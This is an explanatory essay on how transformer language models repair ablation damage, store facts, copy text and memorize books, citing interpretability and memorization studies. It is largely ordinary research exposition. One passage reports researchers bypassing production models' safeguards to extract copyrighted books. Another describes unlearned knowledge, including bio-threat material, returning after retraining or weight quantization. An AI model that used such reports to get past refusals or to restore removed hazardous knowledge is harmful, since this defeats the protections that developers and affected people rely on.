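In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation when a model recalls facts. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family 1,209 prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They then replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

A component's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the predicted token's logit. If nothing else changed, ablating a layer would lower the logit by exactly this amount. But for attention layers in the middle of the network, changes in later components compensated for about 70 percent of the loss. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more after the ablation. Late MLP layers, which often lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. As in all self-repair, the weights stay fixed and the compensation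 happens within a single forward pass.

Rushing and Nanda looked for self-repair in ordinary text by ablating individual heads in several families of models. They measured self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. For example, if a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but on average it was incomplete. It also varied widely from token to token, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

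### How a lost contribution comes back

Part of this recovery comes from normalization rather than from other heads or neurons. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream vector to a standard size. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the rescaling enlarges what remains. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and removing the head increases the scaling by 2 percent. The remaining 9.5 becomes 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30 percent of a removed head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as a rough indication. The rescaling restores none of the lost information, just as brightening the image from a cut hologram restores none of its lost detail.

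Neurons can also compensate by doing less. Suppose a head adds 1 to a token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and found that a few neurons often account for much of it. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the most helpful of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer made up for a tenth of the head's lost direct effect in over 40 percent of the cases examined. Which neurons helped most varied between prompts.

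In the name task, Gupta and colleagues ablated the ten strongest name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the model made up for 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Copy-suppression heads contributed 0.32 of this. These heads normally lower the logit of a word that the model is about to repeat, and after the ablation they lowered it less. The other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and normalization accounted for the remaining 0.14.

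They also compared six Pythia models, which share the same training data in the same order. In each model they removed retrieval heads until the direct loss was about 0.8 logits:

| Parameters | Direct loss (logits) | Loss at the output (logits) | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
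| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models favoured the right name slightly more after the damage than before. In the largest, about two thirds of the loss reached the output, partly because it has less suppression to release, about 0.2 logits compared with 1.1 in the smallest. Its other heads still help, since holding the most responsive ones at their normal outputs raised the loss from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in different heads may cancel much of this help, but they did not test it.

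Rounding the retrieval heads' weights to four bits produced a similar trend. In the smallest model, 55 percent of the direct loss reached the output, compared with 91 percent in the largest. These findings come from one task with templated prompts, and the researchers always left the copy-suppression heads intact. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a much larger model would survive the same damage as GPT-2 Small.

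### Compensation before the damage

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that compensate for an ablated one were already opposing it in the intact model, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. The word "repair" suggests instead that a component changes its behaviour when something breaks.

To test this, they had four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true or false. In each model they found one or two core neurons with a large influence on the verdict, and changed the activations of these neurons by degrees. At a setting of λ = 1, the neurons had their normal values. At λ = −1, they had the values from a matching statement with the opposite verdict, and at λ = 0 they were halfway between the two. A backup that switches on after damage would stay inactive at first and then rise. Most of the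 later components followed a straight line instead:

contribution = a + γλ

For example, if a is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component contributes −0.5 to the correct verdict in the intact model and +0.5 at λ = 0. Both values follow from the same rule, although the component seems to be compensating for the removal. Of 81 components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were negative. Lines fitted at three settings also predicted the contributions at two settings in between fairly well, although other smooth curves might have done the same.

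In GPT-2 Small's name task, seven of the ten heads the method could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes. This may be less at odds with the idea of dormant backups than it seems, because a head that opposes the name movers only weakly would look almost dormant in the intact model. The two accounts differ mainly in whether a backup switches on or responds in proportion to the missing signal. Neither account involves checking the activations against a list of valid patterns.

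### Does training favour run-time correction?

Language models don't lose heads in normal use, so robustness to such a loss seems like a waste of parameters. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backup heads were a result of dropout, which switches off random units during training. But the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied compensated for lost layers even though it was trained without dropout. They speculate that training itself may occasionally break a component, which would favour networks that can work without it.

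There is also a mathematical argument that training could favour error correction. In Bayesian statistics, a solution gets more weight if many nearby parameter settings work equally well. A network that corrects its own errors can still work when some of its parameters are slightly off, so many settings near it should work equally well. Theorists have found a bias towards run-time error correction in one case, but nobody knows whether ordinary neural network training has the same bias.

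Alternatively, self-repair could be a by-product of the way models normally work. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but became more cautious after discovering the role of normalization. They discuss a hypothesis called iterative inference, in which each layer treats the residual stream as a draft of the answer and reduces the remaining error. If the head that would have supplied a name is missing, a later head can add it. As evidence, they found that some heads contribute less when their own output is added to their input. But some basic heads, such as those that keep track of the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

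The suppression that Gupta and colleagues measured also appears to be useful when nothing has been ablated. In the smaller Pythia models, the middle layers favour the right name more strongly than the final output does, and suppression may correct this overshoot. The two developed broadly together during training, though this is only a correlation. If this explanation is right, the release of suppression after ablation is a side effect of a routine correction.

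Garg and Beck show that a network can tolerate errors in its input without being trained to. They trained small transformers only on clean number sequences, then corrupted some of the numbers. The larger network still predicted the next number correctly half the time when 40 percent of the sequence was corrupt. Further training on moderately corrupted sequences, which rewarded correction, raised this limit to 90 percent. But the sequences are highly redundant. In 2, 4, 6, 8, any two neighbouring numbers determine the rest, so the network could recover without any redundancy of its own.

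Most of the self-repair that researchers have explained so far looks like a by-product. Training may still favor error correction, but the existence of backup heads is weak evidence that it does.

### Single weights and single neurons

Some language models contain "super weights", individual weights whose removal ruins the model. If a model's information were spread evenly across its weights, no single weight could matter this much. Subramanian and colleagues set previously identified super weights to zero in five models. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, rose by orders of magnitude in all five. In OLMo-7B it rose from 9.59 to 42,024. That model's accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions, where guessing would give 25 percent, fell from 73.3 to 60.5 percent. In the smaller OLMo-1B, accuracy fell to 27 percent.

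Removing weights from five other models had no measurable effect, but the researchers had chosen those weights by size alone. A large weight is therefore not necessarily a super weight, and these models may still have super weights that weren't tested.

Super weights are a serious problem for the hologram comparison, but they don't show that each fact is stored in a single place. In OLMo-1B, the same nine weights produced the largest activation spikes on all 1,000 text samples, regardless of topic. They seem to support the model's operation as a whole, so removing one is more like switching off the laser than cutting a piece from the plate. A model also can't learn a task by adjusting these weights alone. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights in OLMo-1B, accuracy on the science questions fell from 61 to 26 percent. Training the same number of randomly chosen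 weights in the MLP layers raised it from 61 to 64 percent.

The core neurons in the true-or-false task are more specific. Swapping their activations for those from the opposite statement reduced the model's total margin for the correct verdicts by 53 to 57 percent. Removing the activations would probably do less harm, because a swap also inserts the wrong signal. Knowledge of relations is spread more widely. Subramanian and colleagues describe work by Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that each relation was encoded by many neurons, that different relations shared some of them, and that switching off the neurons for one relation could affect others. This is close to what distributed storage predicts, though the knowledge is still in identifiable groups of neurons and not the whole network.

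### Editing a fact

If a fact has a location, it should be possible to change it there. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for such locations by adding noise to the name of the subject in a prompt, which spoiled the model's answer. They then restored the original activations one place at a time. Restoring them in the middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject's name had a particularly strong effect. By changing one MLP matrix, they could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even when they reworded the prompt.

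Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the tracing results barely predicted which layer was best to edit, although they had looked like strong evidence of which layers stored the fact. Many edits succeeded in layers where tracing had found little sign of the fact.

One explanation is that all layers add to the same residual stream, so an edit in one layer can add enough of "Rome" to outweigh the "Paris" that another layer adds. A successful edit therefore shows that changing that layer can control the answer, but the original fact may still be present elsewhere in the weights.

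### Knowledge that returns after unlearning

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove some of a model's knowledge, such as private data or instructions for making weapons. The knowledge often comes back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the supposedly forgotten facts and tested them on others. The facts were independent, so learning some could not teach a model the rest, but the models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining.

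Knowledge can return even without retraining. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and 83 percent after the researchers rounded the weights to four bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often undid the change. If the allowed values are multiples of 0.1, for example, an original weight of 0.32 and an altered weight of 0.34 both become 0.3.

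In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained networks to imitate a model that had never learned the unwanted material. A network that started from the weights of a model trained on that material relearned it quickly, while one that started from random weights learned it much more slowly. Models that behave similarly can therefore retain very different amounts of unwanted knowledge.

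Leaving material out of the original training also makes it harder for a model to learn later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for 6.9-billion-parameter models. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than models treated with existing unlearning methods did.

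These results are strong evidence that unlearning did not fully remove the facts, but weak evidence that each fact was distributed across the model. A fact stored in a single matrix would also return if unlearning had barely changed that matrix, or had only taught later layers to block its output. To test for distributed storage, researchers would have to erase different parts of a model one at a time, without targeting the fact, and check whether the fact becomes weaker but remains recoverable whichever part they erase.

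## Copying text from the prompt and from the training data

A language model can reproduce text word for word from its prompt, such as an unusual surname, or from its training data, such as the opening of a famous novel. In both cases it recalls the text from a partial cue, as holograms and error-correcting codes can also do. But it retrieves prompt text from activation vectors, which it computes anew for each input, whereas it has to retrieve training text from its weights.

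### How an attention head copies

Ordinary text is very repetitive. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, estimate that about 60 percent of the tokens in a large collection of web text have appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token stretch. Transformers use many of their attention heads to copy such tokens.

A head does two separate things. First, it selects positions. It computes a vector called a query from the current token's residual stream and a vector called a key from the residual stream of each token so far. The inner product of the query q with a key kₛ gives position s a score, and a softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

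aₛ = exp(q·kₛ) / (exp(q·k₁) + exp(q·k₂) + …)

Then it transports information. The head multiplies each position's vector hₛ by a fixed matrix M and adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

output = a₁Mh₁ + a₂Mh₂ + …

The exponential makes the selection sharp. If one position out of 100 has a score of 8 and the others have 0, that position gets 97 percent of the weight. In a text of 2,000 tokens, it would get only 60 percent with the same scores, so a head needs a larger difference in scores to pick out one token from a long text.

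An attention head copies if attending to a token raises that token's own score as the next word. Researchers can check this from the weights alone by computing a table of how much attending to each token in the vocabulary would change every token's score. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a shortcut, counting the table's positive eigenvalues. Many positive eigenvalues suggest that tokens tend to raise their own scores.

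### An induction head at work

Copying is useful only if the head selects the right position. Suppose that a text mentions a "Weddell seal" and that the word "Weddell" comes up again a page later. A model that never learned the name can still predict "seal". If each word is one token, the steps are:

1. At the first "seal", a head in an early layer attends to the position just before it. This previous-token head selects by position, whatever the words are.
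2. It adds a transformed copy of "Weddell" to the vector at "seal", which now contains both the word itself and a record of the word before it.
3. At the second "Weddell", a head in a later layer computes a query that matches this record, so it attends to "seal".
4. The later head copies "seal" to the current position and raises its score as the next token.

The later head is called an induction head, and *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) writes the pattern as [a, b, …, a] → b. The process takes two layers because, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, "seal" and the second "Weddell" share no information until the first head has acted. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports signs that GPT-2 also gets the same result through "pointer arithmetic", which uses positions instead of a record of the previous word.

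Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models damages their ability to learn from the prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models, though the principle stays the same.

The second step uses the additive binding described earlier, in which a fixed matrix gives one item its own slot in a shared vector. "Weddell" serves as the key and "seal" as the item, so an induction head can retrieve an item from its partner, which plain superposition cannot do. This resembles the way a reference beam brings back a scene from a hologram. But a hologram or an associative net overlays all its pairs in one medium, while a transformer keeps each pair in a separate token's vector and compares the cue with all of them. The pairs compete for attention weight but do not corrupt one another in storage, and the amount of storage needed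 grows with the length of the text.

Godey and Artzi tested prompt copying with sequences of random tokens, each repeated once. The first half fully determines the second, and a model can't have memorized the sequence because it occurs nowhere in the training data. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters got worse as the sequences became longer. At a total length of 2,048 tokens, it gave the correct token a probability of about one in a million (as a geometric mean), while random guessing would give about one in 49,000. The model had been trained on texts twice that long, so copying over a distance is less reliable than the simple mechanism suggests.

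### Moving a vector without decoding it

Superposition makes this kind of copying cheap. The transport step is linear, so it treats a sum of features as it would treat each feature alone:

M(f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …) = f₁Mw₁ + f₂Mw₂ + …

The vector at "seal" may also contain features for "animal", "Antarctica" and "singular noun". An attention head can move all of them at once, with their strengths intact, without any part of the network first identifying which features are active. A later layer can then read the ones it uses.

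However, the copy includes the interference, and the head may add more. Each head in GPT-2 Small can pass on at most 64 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. For 20 active features with random directions, interference in a reading has a standard deviation of about 0.16 in 768 dimensions and about 0.54 in 64. A head that passed on a random part of the vector would make most features hard to read. Training can avoid this by fitting the matrix to the features that matter for the head's task, but then the head no longer copies every feature.

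*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on what heads pass on. The researchers studied the name movers and backup heads that GPT-2 Small uses in the name task from the previous section. When they removed the direction for the name itself from the name movers' contribution, most of the backup heads responded much as before. The backups must therefore depend on something else in the copied vectors, which the researchers did not identify.

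### Suppressing a copy

Copying can also cause errors. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 Small favour "love", because words that have occurred once often occur again. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7, a head in a late layer, counteracts this. Like a copying head, it attends to the earlier occurrence of whatever token the model is about to repeat, but it lowers that token's score instead of raising it. This makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

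The weights support this description. For 85 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token places it among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowers most. When the model is predicting a given token, the head's strongest match is with that same token in 96 percent of cases. When the researchers removed everything the head does except copy suppression, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions for web text remained.

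Copy suppression explains part of self-repair. When the name movers are removed, the name's score is lower, so L10H7 suppresses it less. L10H7 and a second suppressing head accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair by later components in the name task. The backup heads, by contrast, become more active, attending more to a name once the name movers stop copying it.

Calling copy suppression error correction would be a stretch, because the head suppresses right repetitions as well as wrong ones. On repeated random sequences, where repetition is always right, L10H7 opposed the correct token more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small. The head lowers the average error because the model is otherwise too confident. Removing its direct effect changed the model from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. McDougall and colleagues do not know why training produces such heads, and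 restraining overconfidence is one of the explanations they consider.

### The weights as a hologram

A model can also recite a book that is not in its prompt, which none of this explains. William Benzon's essay *Are (at least some) Large Language Models Holographic Memory Stores?* proposes that the weights are the hologram. Benzon describes the 175 billion weights behind ChatGPT as "the superposition of all the texts in the training corpus". In his comparison, the prompt is the reference beam, and the model has to sweep its whole memory for each new piece of text, just as the beam lights the whole plate at once. He calls the essay "quick and dirty notes" and offers the comparison as a metaphor for now, though he suspects it is more than that.

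"Superposition" here refers to texts overlaid in the weights rather than features overlaid in an activation vector, and a network could have one without the other.

A standard transformer does sweep its memory, in that it uses nearly all its weights for every token. But a network that adds two numbers does too, so we can infer little from this about how a transformer stores text. The proposal's other two claims, that the weights contain all the texts and that a prompt retrieves them as a beam retrieves a picture from a hologram, are easier to test.

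### How much text the weights can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured storage by training small transformers on random strings. One random string doesn't help to predict another, so a model can predict the training strings better than chance only by memorizing them. The researchers counted how many fewer bits are needed to specify a string with the model than without it. For example, a string of 64 tokens drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities contains 704 bits. If a trained model gives each correct token a probability of one half, 64 bits are enough to specify the string, so the model has stored the other 640.

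As the number of training strings grew, the amount the models memorized rose and then levelled off at around 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the bits in a weight do not hold retrievable data. On real text, models memorized specific passages until they reached this capacity, and then relied more on general patterns.

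Other studies give lower figures:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li of about 2 bits per parameter for made-up facts.
- *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.00 bits for a small set of extra weights added to a pretrained model. This is a lower bound, partly because the training was short.
- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) arrives at 0.78 to 0.83 bits in a task with random labels.

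The capacity therefore depends on the task and the training, but even at the highest estimate a model could not store all its training texts word for word. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of the training data. Divided equally, that is 0.002 bits per token, or a tenth of a bit for a passage of 50 tokens, which is too little to recover the passage with any cue.

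A single book, however, takes up almost no room. Suppose a book has 100,000 tokens, and a model trained on English text but not on this book needs 3 bits to encode each one. A model with 70 billion parameters could store the book in about a millionth of its capacity. The weights can therefore store some texts completely if they store very little of most others, and researchers have found this pattern.

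### Which passages come back

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They moved through each book in steps of ten characters, gave the model 50 tokens at each step and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1 percent. This threshold requires an average probability of about 87 percent for each token, because the probability of the whole passage is the product of the token probabilities. Fifty tokens at 90 percent each have a joint probability of only 0.5 percent.

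On average, Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce about 0.6 percent of the passages in the collection the books came from, but the share varied enormously between books. For two of the books, the table gives the share that each model could reproduce with at least the stated probability.

| Model | Book | 1% | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
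| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Both books were in both models' training data. If the weights were an equal superposition of all the texts, each model should reproduce every book about equally poorly.

Llama 3.1 70B recalls more text when given a longer cue, as the hologram comparison predicts. It could reproduce about 12.5 percent of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* with 50 tokens of context and nearly 80 percent with 800. In the holophone, too, the recalled signal gets stronger relative to the noise as the cue gets longer. An exact index would gain little from the longer cue, because fifteen or twenty tokens are usually enough to identify one place among trillions.

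The gain could also arise because a longer prompt gives the induction heads more names and phrases to copy and conveys the style and subject of the book. These cannot be enough by themselves, because when Cooper and colleagues gave the same model 800-token prompts from a novel published after its training, it reproduced only the copyright notice. But they could help the model recall text it had weakly memorized, so the measurements do not show how much of the gain comes from the weights. Some parts of books could not be extracted even with 800-token prompts, so a longer prompt does not always help.

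Commercial models can recite books as well. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them in August and September 2025 by giving each the opening of a book and then repeatedly asking for more. It counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book and Grok 3 produced 70.3 percent, both on a plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 percent, but only after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. They also had to bypass GPT-4.1's safeguards, and it produced 4.0 percent before refusing to continue after the first chapter. Most attempts with other books recovered 10 percent or less. Because refusals and settings differed, the figures do not show which model has memorized the most.

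### Repetition in training

The obvious explanation for the differences between books is that popular texts occur many times in the training data. Cooper and colleagues did not vary the number of copies, so their evidence is indirect. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, could reproduce only a few short parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. These were quotations that appear all over the internet, including verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama. The seven largest models in the study also memorized the same two parts of *Beloved*, which both contain famous, widely copied lines.

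Training methods also affect how much text a model can reproduce. Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce 49.1 percent of *The Alchemist*, while two models of similar size from other companies could reproduce only 3.9 and 5.8 percent. The number of copies in each company's data may account for some of this difference, but nobody outside the companies can check.

Repeating an item in a holographic store strengthens its signal but adds noise to the others. In the earlier sum of 50 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions, each stored vector had a signal of 1 and noise of 0.22. If one vector enters the sum ten times, its signal rises to 10, but the noise for each of the others rises to 0.38, so their signal-to-noise ratio falls from 4.5 to 2.6. A famous book stored this way would make obscure ones harder to recover. Neural network training limits this effect because it changes the weights in response to errors.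 Once a model predicts a passage well, training on it again changes the weights very little, whereas a plain sum adds the full vector every time.

### Why copies can be exact

The holophone's recall was mostly noise, but Llama 3.1 70B can recite pages of text with almost no errors. A likely reason is that a language model chooses each token from a fixed vocabulary. Its last layer scores every token by taking the inner product of the final activation vector with that token's vector. If the program running the model then picks the token with the highest score, it performs the same operation as the clean-up step in Plate's scheme, with the vocabulary as the list of valid items. Noise in the activation vector then affects the output only if it changes which token scores highest.

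Suppose the correct token's logit is 5 higher than the next highest, and noise shifts this gap with a standard deviation of 1. The model then picks the wrong token about once in 3.5 million choices, so it would probably reproduce a book of 100,000 tokens without error. If the standard deviation doubles, it picks the wrong token about once in 160 choices, or some 600 times in the book. As with an error-correcting code, the output is flawless until the noise reaches a certain level, then deteriorates quickly.

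How often the same weights reproduce a passage depends heavily on how the program chooses tokens. By Cooper and colleagues' figures, if every correct token has a probability of 87 percent, a program that samples tokens according to their probabilities reproduces a 50-token passage about once in a thousand attempts. A program that always takes the most probable token reproduces it every time. Cooper and colleagues also mention later work that often recovered passages near the 0.1 percent threshold almost word for word, in a single attempt, with a fixed search procedure.

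This argument still rests on how the output layer works, since none of these studies set out to test whether token choice acts as a decoder. One test would be to add noise to the final activation vector while a model recites. If token choice does act as a decoder, the text should stay perfect at first and then break down over a narrow range of noise levels.

Language models also differ from codes in how errors can be detected. A code's decoder restores a whole block, and it can detect errors because most blocks are invalid. In a language model every token is valid, so nothing marks a wrong one as an error. The program adds it to the text, and the model then treats it as part of the prompt. In this respect a wrong token is like the valid but incorrect codeword that a Hamming decoder returns after two bit flips.

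A model reciting memorized text can still recover from some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the first few characters of Harry Potter, "Mr. and Mrs. D", and let it continue. Its context held at most the last 3,000 tokens, so it soon contained only the model's own output. The model wrote a nearly complete copy of the book, with a similarity of 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It made small errors in spacing and italics and sometimes skipped a one-line paragraph, but it continued with the right text afterwards. Plausibly, the thousands of correct tokens in the prompt outweighed the few wrong ones. The redundancy would then be in the text, as when a reader recovers from a misprint.

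However, the researchers' program helped the model reproduce the text. When the output would have stopped at the end of a chapter, the program inserted the next chapter heading. It also kept eight candidate continuations at a time and dropped the less probable ones, so it could abandon a wrong token if a different one led to more probable text. This is more like decoding a whole block of an error-correcting code than choosing one token at a time is. Cooper and colleagues describe the result as an extreme case that does not represent most books.

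### Learning the vocabulary as a codebook

Token choice can restore a copy only if the model has learned to predict the right token, which can be hard with a large vocabulary. Godey and Artzi trained models with 135 million parameters on sequences that repeat a single symbol. With 512,000 possible symbols, the ordinary model predicted the symbol correctly only 34 percent of the time.

The model's final vector has 576 dimensions, enough for a nearest-item decoder to tell the symbols apart almost every time. Even among 512,000 random directions in that space, no two are likely to overlap by more than about 0.3. Godey and Artzi attribute the problem to training, where the error signal from all the symbols has to pass back through the narrow output layer. In the models they measured, that layer removes more than 99 percent of the signal's strength.

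They therefore added a second output, which chooses a position in the prompt and copies the token there. This solved the task at every vocabulary size. In their 1.7-billion-parameter models, it also reduced the number of induction heads on short repeated sequences from 13–15 to 4. It did not improve models that read text one byte at a time, whose 257 symbols are fewer than the dimensions of the final vector. A fixed list of tokens is therefore only partly a ready-made codebook, because the network has to learn to use every entry.

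### Attention, frequency and the two analogies

As both analogies suggest, a fragment of a text brings back the rest, a longer fragment usually works better, and small errors in the activations don't necessarily change the text the model produces. For text in the prompt, attention selects what to retrieve, as the reference beam does in a hologram, but it doesn't overlay the items. Storage also doesn't have to be holographic for accuracy to decline gradually as items are added. In one of Godey and Artzi's tests, a model could consult a set of documents only through the keys of its copying output, one for each token. Its accuracy on questions fell gradually as the researchers added irrelevant paragraphs, and was still 34 to 38 percent with 500 of them.

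The hologram comparison is more plausible for text stored in the weights, since many passages must share the same parameters and a longer prompt helps the model recall a passage. But the comparison can't predict which books a model will recite, which seems to depend mainly on how often the text occurred in training, along with the model's size and how its developers trained it. The extraction experiments also don't show whether a memorized book is spread over all the weights or concentrated in some of them, because they vary the prompt but don't damage the weights.
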